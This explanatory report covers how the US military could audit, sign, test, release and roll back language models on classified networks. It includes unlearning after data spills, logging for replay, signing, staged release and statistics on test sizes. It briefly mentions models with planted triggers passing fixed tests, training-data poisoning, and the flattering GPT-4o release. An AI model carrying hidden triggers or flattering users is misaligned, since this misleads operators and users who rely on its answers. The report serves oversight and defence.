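When engineers train a model to forget a document, they usually train it on other material at the same time so that it keeps its useful abilities. The model becomes less likely to produce the document's wording, but it may still reveal the same fact when someone asks differently. Zhang and colleagues note that knowledge is spread through a model and entangled with its general abilities, so removing it cleanly is almost impossible.

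There is also good evidence that a model can retain information it has stopped repeating. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models with ordinary safety training reproduced very little text from copyrighted books. After researchers fine-tuned the models on one author's novels, the models produced long exact passages from other authors' books. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on simple synthetic stories had almost no effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an earlier case in which fine-tuning ChatGPT caused it to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles.

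The extracted passages came from the models' earlier training, not from the new examples. These experiments show how a secret that seems to be gone could return, although they didn't test unlearning. One team might train a model to unlearn a report, check that the model no longer repeats it, and pass the model to another team. The second team could then fine-tune the model on harmless reports in a similar style and bring the secret back. A model derived from classified weights should therefore keep the original model's classification label, however harmless the new training data is.

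If the secret is only in an adapter, staff can delete the adapter and train a new one without the document. The shared weights never changed, so they do not contain the secret. If the secret is in the main weights, the sound approach is to return to a version saved before the spillage and retrain from there. Suppose a contractor trains a model in monthly stages, saves a copy after each, and finds in December that a forbidden report entered the training data in September. Returning to the August copy means repeating four months of training instead of the whole year. Without a saved copy, the contractor has to start again from the supplier's original model.

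The department could also keep the contaminated model and restrict it to people cleared for the spilled document. This is sensible if that group is large enough to need its own model. Security staff would still have to treat earlier users as people who may have seen the secret, and check any answers those users saved.

Destroying the weights is the right choice when nobody can tell which forbidden documents went into training, or when too few people are cleared for all of them to justify keeping the model. Staff would also need to destroy backups and any models trained from those weights.

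The decision should depend partly on how long the information must stay secret. If the spilled report gives the route of a convoy that leaves on Tuesday, the route may no longer be secret by the time anyone has retrained the model, so blocking access until the convoy arrives could be enough. If the report names a human source, the name may need protection for decades, so the department should retrain or destroy the model.

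## What can an auditor reconstruct afterwards?

If a model reveals a secret to the wrong person, security staff need to know who received it and which version of the model produced it. An auditor investigating a wrong answer needs that information and several other records. How much of this the department keeps for language models on classified networks is not publicly known. The requirements below follow from how such systems work, not from a published military standard.

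Suppose that on 12 March an analyst on SIPRNet asks whether a warehouse near a port is still in military use. The model replies that the building has been empty since January. In September, new evidence shows that it held missiles the whole time, and an inspector has to find out why the answer was wrong. The model may have misread an accurate report, or the search software may have missed the report. The analyst may not have had permission to see it. Someone may have added a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore anything more than a month old. Retraining the model might fix the misreading, but it would not fix the other problems.

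A saved copy of the answer shows what the analyst received. To find the cause of the error, the inspector has to run the system again as it was in March and change one part at a time. If adding the missing report corrects the answer, the search was probably at fault.

### What the log has to contain

| Record | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights and any adapters | It identifies the version that answered |
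| System prompt | It may have told the model to ignore older reports |
| Filters | One may have removed a sentence about missiles |
| Retrieval store as it was on 12 March, and the documents fetched | They show whether the right report existed and whether the software found it |
| Memory | A note from February may have called the warehouse abandoned |
| Sampling settings | They control how the software picks each word fragment |
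| Tool calls and their results | A database may have returned an old entry |
| The analyst's identity, clearance and compartments on that day | They determine which documents the software could fetch |

The log also needs the exact question, any earlier conversation, the answer, and the versions of the software and processors that ran the model.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so the operator has to keep the weights as well.

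A text system needs little disk space to store its model versions and logs. Six versions of a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 840 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If analysts ask 10,000 questions a day and each log entry is 100 kilobytes, the log grows by one gigabyte a day.

If the operator saved only the documents that the software fetched from the retrieval store, an auditor could see what the model received but not what the search missed. The operator could instead keep every version of every document, with the dates it entered and left the store. Permissions need dates too, because if the analyst lost access to a compartment in May, asking the question again under her September permissions would fetch different reports.

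The log should contain the results of tool calls as well as the commands. A database query run in March may return a different result in September, and repeating a command that sent a message would send the message again.

### What a missing record costs

Suppose the weights, system prompt, filters and memory each had six versions that could have been in use. If the log does not record which version of each was running, there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible configurations. If it records the versions of two of the four parts, 36 remain.

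The inspector could test all 1,296 configurations. Running each one 20 times, at ten seconds a run, would take about three days on one machine. But several configurations may give the same wrong answer. If 5% of them do, about 65 remain, and some may suggest that a filter caused the error while others suggest the system prompt did. The inspector could then list possible causes but couldn't determine which one was responsible.

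This also assumes that all the old versions still exist. If somebody overwrote the system prompt in April without saving the old one, an auditor can't recover it through testing.

### Why the same settings can give different answers

Even with a complete log, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the March answer word for word. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (word fragment). The text may vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), although people often assume it won't.

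Repeating a computation may not give the same result, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

Servers usually process several users' requests in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks the order of additions according to the shape of the calculation, so the same request can produce slightly different token scores in different batches. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a list of ingredients continues with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. The model then computes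 every later token from different text, so one switch can change the rest of the answer.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that a common explanation for varying answers, that processors do additions in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. The same batch of requests can give the same result every time, but a user's request may land in a different batch on each run. The warehouse answer could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the server. Exact replay might also require details of their requests, though recording only their number and lengths would reveal much less than copying the text.

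*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports a test of a single prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under greedy decoding. Researchers ran the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. In the batch of 8, the output first differed from the solo run at token 58. The outputs from the other three batches matched the solo run. One prompt can't show how often this happens, but an inspector who got the same output in three replays could still be wrong to assume that the system will always repeat it.

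Changing the hardware can have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, a number format that keeps two or three significant digits, the length of the answers varied considerably. With FP32, which keeps about seven, the variation nearly disappeared. But FP32 needs twice as much memory for the weights, and it won't reproduce an answer that the server computed in BF16.

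According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. Some newer software gives identical outputs regardless of which other requests are processed in the same batch. An operator who wants exact replays would have to install it before the model produces the disputed answer.

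Without such software, the inspector can run the question many times and compare the meaning of the answers instead of their wording. If the model answers that the warehouse is empty in 180 of 200 runs, the configuration explains the error well. If it never gives that answer, a record may be wrong, or the March answer may have been rare. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in any one run has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 runs.

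### How model signing works

The inspector also needs to know that the weights on the server were the ones the supplier delivered. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a specification for signing models, which can show this. Signing is useful because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF notes. The process has four steps when a lineage record is added.

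1. The supplier's software calculates a hash for every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list. The list can include the weights, settings, training datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The supplier signs the whole list with a private key, a secret number that only the supplier should have. The signature goes in a separate file.
3. When a server loads the model, it checks the signature and then calculates the hashes again from the files it has, as the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* describes. If a file has changed, its hash won't match the list.
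4. Whoever trains a new version records the hashes of its data and its parent model, then signs that record too.

The project's most convenient way of signing uses Sigstore, a public service that ties each signature to an identity and records it in a public log. Suppliers can watch the log for signatures they did not make, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. This method doesn't suit a secret network like SIPRNet, which has no connection to the log, and an entry might reveal that a secret model exists. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a simpler check that uses a public key the host already trusts. With that check, the department would need its own log to catch somebody using a stolen key.

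The tools are fairly new. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0, which Sigstore's developers built with OpenSSF, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer says NVIDIA's and Google's public model libraries are adopting the standard. It is not publicly known whether the suppliers of models on classified networks use it.

A valid signature shows that the weights have not changed since someone signed them, so a model poisoned before signing would still pass the check. An outdated version also keeps its valid signature, so the server has to log which version it loaded. A signature on the weights does not cover the system prompt or the filters, although the operator could put those files on a separate signed list.

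### Linking a model to its data

Signed lineage records can form a chain:

record_k = [ H(weights_k), H(data_k), H(code_k), H(record_k−1) ]

H is the hash and k is the version number. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so editing an old record breaks its link to the next.

Suppose version 5 of the model answered the warehouse question. Its record lists version 4 as its parent and includes the 20,000 reports that a contractor trained it on in February. The inspector finds that three of those reports wrongly describe the port as abandoned. She then checks the records of later versions and finds that versions 6 and 7 came from version 5, so they may have inherited the error.

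Developers already have formats for much of this information. On GitHub, the developer ralphbean described three that can work together. An OpenSSF signature covers the model's files, a provenance statement describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists its datasets and parent models. ralphbean asked whether the signature should also cover the hashes of the other two. If it doesn't, somebody could remove an embarrassing lineage record and the model would still pass its signature check.

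A chain contains only the information people record in it. Suppliers usually treat their training data as a trade secret, so the department's chain for a commercial model would probably begin on the day the model arrived. An auditor can use a dataset's hash to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to recover a deleted one. After a spillage, staff may have to delete data that a later inspector would need.

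### Finding where the answer went

By September the analyst may have pasted the warehouse answer into a report, and other analysts may have cited it. The inspector has to find those reports to correct them.

Each machine-written passage could carry a label with the log number of the answer, the model's version and the name of the person who checked the claim. Staff could then find every report that used a faulty answer, and a contractor could leave the affected passages out of the next training set. A label might have led officers to check the false report about a Chinese ship before aircraft took off.

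An analyst who copies plain text into a new document leaves the label behind. As a backup, software could compare new reports with the log and flag any run of, say, 12 identical words. This check would miss a passage that a person or a second model had rewritten, which is roughly what happened with the ship report.

The label also needs to distinguish facts from wording. If staff mark every document in which a model corrected the spelling, nearly every report may carry the same label, and readers will ignore it. A model's unverified claim that a warehouse is empty should keep its label even after a person has rewritten the sentence.

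### When the evidence is itself secret

A log entry needs a label that covers the question, the documents and the answer, just as a model's label has to cover its training data. A single log for all users would hold material from many compartments, and one thief or careless administrator could expose it all. The operator could keep a separate log for each compartment and put only hashes of the entries in a general log. An inspector could then check, without reading the entries, that nobody had altered or deleted any of them.

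The supplier knows most about the weights but may never learn that the answer was wrong. Under the Claude Gov arrangement, for example, Anthropic couldn't see users' prompts. Outside researchers can test the public version of a model, but they don't have the March system prompt or the reports about the port. If the department had fine-tuned its copy, they wouldn't have the right weights either.

Only government inspectors are left to do the audit, and they need the clearance, access to every compartment involved and some knowledge of how language models fail. There is no public count of inspectors who meet all three requirements. If an office had 200 inspectors, one in ten had access to the relevant compartments, and one in ten of those could test a model, only two could do the audit.

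### What the watchdogs have reported

Some inspectors do get access. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines in detail four military AI purchases chosen from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. GAO found that the department did not require officials to record lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. The department agreed to change this.

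GAO also repeated an earlier warning that "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most of the normal federal purchasing rules, can reduce accountability and transparency. The department used these agreements for its July 2025 contracts with four leading AI companies.

The public can learn less about Maven. The defence department's internal watchdog, now called the Department of War Office of Inspector General (OIG), evaluated Maven with its counterpart at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis. Their February 2026 report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified, and no redacted version is available (DoD OIG, 2026). Even the text of its one recommendation is withheld from the public listing.

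NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) nevertheless includes a short summary. The evaluators found significant progress in bringing Maven into the agency's work, but no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities, and they recommended a documented one. The summary gives no accuracy figures and no information on whether anyone could reconstruct a past detection.

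In June the Department of War's inspector general began checking whether officials had acted on earlier recommendations. Two of the five reports listed in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) are classified.

An audit of Advana, a data platform that collects records from 437 of the department's systems, is more relevant to the warehouse case. The Department of War OIG (2026) found that the platform's managers had no effective process for monitoring user access. They had also connected 78 of 387 non-financial source systems without data-sharing agreements, and had given 26 of 29 users with special privileges access without accurate and complete request forms. If a model relied on a platform like this, an inspector might be unable to establish who could have changed a record in March.

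According to MeriTalk, the managers blamed the gaps on staff shortages and turnover, and on their belief that the standards did not apply to every source system. They disagreed with 10 of the 12 recommendations. The Department of War later announced that outside examiners had given its War Data Platform a clean opinion for the period up to 30 June 2026. That examination covered controls over financial reporting, so it doesn't settle the auditors' concerns about the non-financial data.

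GAO's broadest recent review, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reported that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO noted in a separate review that the department is exempt from the rule requiring other agencies to list their uses of AI.

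GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven respondents said their office would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if it had chosen them at random, the true share of respondents who did not know could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025, before the large expansion of commercial models on classified networks.

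The department's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where officials discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

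### The 72-hour rule

A standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires defence contractors to report certain cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours of discovering them. In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of a separate cybersecurity certification scheme, but a Department of War memorandum (2026) shows that it still required contractors to meet the clause's basic security standard.

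The clause applies when an incident affects a contractor's unclassified system that handles protected defence information, or the information on it. It also covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support", which means transport or logistics essential to a military operation. A model that answers intelligence questions on SIPRNet would not normally fit either description. Other rules cover security incidents on classified systems, and cloud services have their own clause.

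A wrong answer may not count as a cyber incident. The clause defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or could harm them. A hacker's poisoning of a training file would probably meet that definition, but a model's misreading of a warehouse report probably wouldn't. The alleged leak of passwords from NIPRNet looks more like a cyber incident, although the clause's application could depend on whether the contractor or the government owned the affected system.

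According to the Federal Register's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information, Cyber Incident Reporting, and Cloud Computing*, contractors make about 16,200 submissions a year under this clause and related rules, and each takes about 25 minutes on average. The number of submissions doesn't measure how often AI models fail.

After reporting an incident, the contractor must preserve images (complete copies) of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The period starts with the report, so images preserved after a September report would show the systems as they were in September. If the operator deletes its ordinary logs after 90 days, it would have deleted the record of the warehouse answer on 10 June, before anyone knew the answer was wrong.

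## How can a changed model be tested, released and withdrawn?

An audit usually starts after people have relied on a bad answer. Engineers can find many of a changed model's faults sooner by releasing it in stages, and can limit the damage from the rest by keeping the old version ready to restore.

Software companies have long had ways to test, release and withdraw ordinary programs, but how the US military does this with models on classified networks is mostly secret. The Anthropic litigation revealed that the department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before approving it, but not what the tests were. The steps below therefore apply general engineering practice to an invented case. A model on SIPRNet summarises intercepted messages but sometimes gets the dates wrong, and a contractor wants to retrain it on corrected examples.

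### A release in stages

The operator first freezes the running version's weights, system prompt, filters and tools. If someone also edited the prompt in the same week, the testers couldn't tell which change had affected the answers. The frozen version still gives the analysts wrong dates, so they need a warning about them.

The contractor then trains a copy on separate machines. If the run goes badly, the analysts aren't affected, because they are still using the old version. But a poisoned or mislabelled example harms the copy as much as it would have harmed the original.

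Next, testers give both versions a fixed set of questions that they have kept out of training, so that the new version can't have memorised the answers. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK directive better known as JSP 936, requires three separate sets of data: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for a separate team to verify the result. The third set is useful because developers who run the same test every week tend to keep whichever version scores best on it. After a while, a good score may show only that they have tuned the model to the test.

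Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 915, correcting 40 of the old mistakes but making 25 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 12, so the improvement isn't certain. The testers should also read the 25 new mistakes, because an average can hide a loss in one area. If 20 of them involve ships' names, the retraining has probably made the model worse at handling those names.

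A fixed test can't detect a fault that its questions don't cover. A model with a planted trigger would probably pass, and so would one that can't read a message format the enemy adopted last month.

The operator can find some of these faults by running the new version in shadow mode. The software sends each live question to both versions, shows the analyst only the old version's answer, and saves the new version's answer for the testers. This roughly doubles the computing required. If analysts ask 10,000 questions a day and the two answers differ in substance 3% of the time, the testers have 300 pairs to read each day.

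Reviewers who compare the old and new versions in shadow mode will miss any error that both make. They also can't see how a conversation with the new version would have gone, because the analyst's next question responds to the old version's answer. AI agents are harder to run in shadow mode because two versions with real tools might both send the same message. The operator therefore has to give the new version simulated tools, which may not behave like the real ones.

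After that, perhaps 20 analysts start using the new version for real work. The operator can then see how people respond to it, for example whether they stop checking the dates it gives. Users' opinions aren't enough, since the people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it. A small group will also encounter few of the rare faults. If 20 analysts each ask 50 questions a day for five days, they ask 5,000 questions, and a fault that appears once in 10,000 questions has about a 39% chance of turning up.

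### How many tests are enough?

Testers can't check every possible input, so they have to estimate the failure rate from a sample. In a guidebook for government test teams, the Department of Defense (2025) said that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in the input.

If a model fails a fraction p of the time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident, testers look for the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%:

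(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model gets through 300 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the model changes every week, repeating the test for each version takes 52 × 300 = 15,600 trials a year.

The table assumes that a person needs five minutes to grade each answer.

| What the testers want to show | Trials per version | Trials per year with weekly versions | Hours of grading per year |
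|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% overall | 300 | 15,600 | 1,300 |
| Below 1% on each of ten kinds of task | 3,000 | 156,000 | 13,000 |
| Below 0.1% overall | 3,000 | 156,000 | 13,000 |
| Below 0.1% on each of ten kinds of task | 30,000 | 1,560,000 | 130,000 |

One person could do the work in the top row, while the bottom row would take about 67 people. Software can grade a date, but judging whether a summary has left out an important doubt takes a person, or a second model that also makes mistakes. Releasing a new version monthly instead of weekly would cut all of these figures by about 77%, but known faults would stay in the deployed model longer.

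The rule also often rejects good models. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Testers who want to allow one failure need about 475 trials for the same confidence, and about 630 to allow two. They have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence. Some bad versions will pass even when testers follow the rule. If every weekly version failed just over 1% of the time, the 300-trial test would pass two or three a year.

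The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one ten times, they have closer to 30 trials than 300, and the limit they can claim rises to about 10%. An enemy also doesn't choose inputs at random, and one who finds a kind of message that the model always misreads can choose to send only that kind.

### Watching for drift

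Once everyone is using the new version, its accuracy can still fall because the world changes. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor a system's performance and the environment in which it operates. How often they must do so depends on the context.

Monitoring the environment is quicker because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. A common measure, the population stability index, compares each kind of input's share in testing, b, with its share now, a:

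index = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

If testers checked a detector on images that were 95% desert and 5% forest, and the unit's images are now 70% desert and 30% forest, the index is about 0.52. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift, so staff would get a warning before anyone had checked the detections. But the index covers only the categories that staff chose to count. If the terrain mix had stayed the same and the enemy had started hiding its vehicles under nets, the index would be zero.

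Staff have to check a model's answers against the truth to monitor its performance. Suppose they check 100 answers a week from a model that is normally right 90% of the time, and investigate if 83 or fewer are right. They would get about one false alarm a year. If accuracy fell to 80%, they would have about an 81% chance of an alarm in the first week, but a fall to 88% could go unnoticed for months. Staff also can't check an answer until the truth is known, which can take time, as in the warehouse example.

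### Going back to the old version

A Ministry of Defence directive requires any system that behaves outside acceptable bounds to come out of service until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The directive doesn't explicitly require the operator to keep the previous version ready, but without that version analysts may have nothing to use during the review.

The operator should keep the whole old configuration, because the old weights may not work with tools that engineers have since rewritten. Staff should also practise the switch. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A team that keeps the old version loaded on a spare server might need only minutes, if someone on the night shift has the authority to order the change. Switching back is harder for the Navy's mine-hunting drones, because a submerged one couldn't return to an old model unless it carried a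 copy.

Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one has done. Analysts may have put the new version's answers into reports, and it may have saved misleading notes to a memory that the old version also reads. Staff need the logs to find those reports and notes. The old version still has the fault that led the contractor to retrain it.

Sometimes the operator can't go back to the previous model. The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, so if one of Claude's replacements proves faulty, the practical choices are another supplier's model or no model. The Ministry of Defence says training should include situations where people have to fall back on other ways of working. It also tells teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which roughly means stopping or continuing in a reduced form. Analysts can read messages themselves if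 a summarising tool stops, but a system that controls an aircraft can't just stop in flight. For aircraft, the UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) points to "architectural mitigation", which generally means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes.

### What the rules require after a change

Among the British and American rules considered here, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 deals most directly with retraining. A team that updates a model with new training data must test both its existing and its new behaviour. These tests should rule out catastrophic forgetting, among other effects. Teams must also show that the AI still performs satisfactorily after a substantial change to the system that hosts it, such as new processors. The directive allows systems that learn in service, but teams should explain in their plans how they will control the learning and maintain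 confidence in the result.

The directive sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. Teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk, and the cover note calls much of the directive an "ideal end state". The directive doesn't cover common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if the risk from their output is low. In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre added a practical handbook. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle and recommends "model cards", short documents, kept up to date by staff, that record a model's purpose, performance and limitations.

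The US Department of Defense based authorisations to operate on its Risk Management Framework until 2025. According to Sivesind (2025), in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*, the framework relied heavily on static checklists. Its replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, has five phases and ten basic principles. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes the new construct as focused on automation, continuous monitoring and resilience.

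Continuous monitoring should suit a frequently changing model better than a two-year-old checklist would. Both frameworks are about cybersecurity, though. Automated monitoring might detect that someone had replaced a weights file without permission, but it would be much less likely to detect that an authorised retraining had made the model worse at handling ships' names.

Congress added rules specific to AI in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, to protect systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. A report to Congress was due by 31 August. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

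*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the department's AI. The framework explicitly covers model weights and must address data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. When the department turns the framework into rules for contractors, it must weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI down.

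The American provision closest to the British directive is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and time periods for validation. The law doesn't say whether every new version needs a fresh assessment, so that will depend on the framework. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must use it to assess all major systems by 1 January 2028, by which time companies could have released and replaced several generations of commercial models.

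A system counts as major only if at least 500 people use it each year, so a model trained on two compartments and open to only 12 analysts would fall outside the definition, however dangerous its mistakes. Lawfare also warned that the framework might focus less on safety in practice than the law's text suggests. One purpose stated in the section is to enable the "rapid development or procurement" of models. For the following year's act, the House Armed Services Committee proposed a framework for deploying models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents.

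Section 1513 also requires the department to draw on the security publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2025 NIST proposed AI "overlays", which adapt its existing list of security controls to particular uses, such as fine-tuning a model or running agents. In May 2025 the National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on AI data security. It lists both drift and poisoning as risks, and advises organisations to record where their data came from and use digital signatures to detect changes. Both documents focus more on protecting systems and data than on deciding whether a retrained model is good enough.

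The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical way to handle repeated changes to medical devices. It normally has to review a significant change before the manufacturer can sell the new version. But a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

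A similar plan could work for the Navy's mine detectors. It might let the contractor retrain a detector on new sonar images from the same sensor, provided that, on 3,000 images kept out of training, the new version finds at least as many of the older mine types as the previous one. Officials would approve the plan once, and each update that met its conditions could go straight to the drones. This would work less well when a supplier replaces a general language model, because the department can't describe in advance everything that will change.

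### The 30-day target

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the instruction in the same terms. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* goes slightly further, saying that the latest models must reach troops within 30 days. The memo also makes the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models.

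The memo makes no exception for classified networks and says elsewhere that the department will offer leading models at all classification levels. ChatGPT needed months of security testing before it could handle even unclassified work, so meeting the target on SIPRNet would require much faster approval.

The Department of War wants to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing, certification and authorisations to operate. It also wants its organisations to accept one another's authorisations quickly. That would avoid repeating security checks, but a model that one command has tested on maintenance records may fail on another's intelligence reports. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including the department's own testing rules. Congress left the department to write most of the detailed tests, so the law may not prevent the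 board from waiving them.

The argument for speed is strong when the current version has a known fault. When Maven's detectors failed in Ukraine, for example, each extra week spent testing replacements would have kept the faulty versions in use. Emil Michael said the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential". GovCIO Media describes the strategy as partly a response to China's military build-up.

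Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has argued that a purchasing system designed for fixed hardware is poorly suited to software that keeps changing, according to *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare*, a syndicated blog post on Security Boulevard. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that since April the UK Ministry of Defence has sent software and AI purchases through a three-month fast track. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Much of that time went on the purchasing process, so a government can award contracts faster without reducing testing.

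Besides removing paperwork, the memo says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But a new version's faults are unknown, while users may already have learned to work around those of the old one. The new version may refuse different requests or misinterpret a system prompt that engineers wrote for the old one. A classified network also has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a subtle fault may go unnoticed for longer.

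A calculation can compare the two risks. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions a day and gets 4% of them wrong. A new version would get 2% wrong if it is sound, but it has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that makes 20% of its answers wrong. Assume that 30 days of testing would reveal the fault.

If the new version is sound, waiting 30 days to test it causes 600 avoidable errors. There is a 90% chance that it is sound, so waiting causes 540 errors on average. If the new version is faulty, releasing it at once causes 160 extra errors a day until someone notices and restores the old one. There is a 10% chance that it is faulty, so immediate release causes an average of 16 extra errors for each day the fault would go unnoticed. The two averages are equal if the fault would go unnoticed for about 34 days. Immediate release is better if staff would notice the fault within a week, and testing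 is better if they would need three months.

Releasing the new version to one analyst in 20 would cut the average number of errors caused by a hidden fault from 16 a day to 0.8, but the other 19 would keep getting the old version's mistakes. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although the false report about the Chinese ship was more dangerous than thousands of wrong dates. A model that helps to choose targets therefore needs longer testing than one that tidies summaries.

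On these assumptions, the department could safely release models faster if its staff got better at noticing and removing bad versions. The Department of War memo requires monthly reports on deployment speed for its leading AI projects, and measures of how much people use AI and how it affects their missions. It doesn't require a measure of how long a faulty model stays in service.
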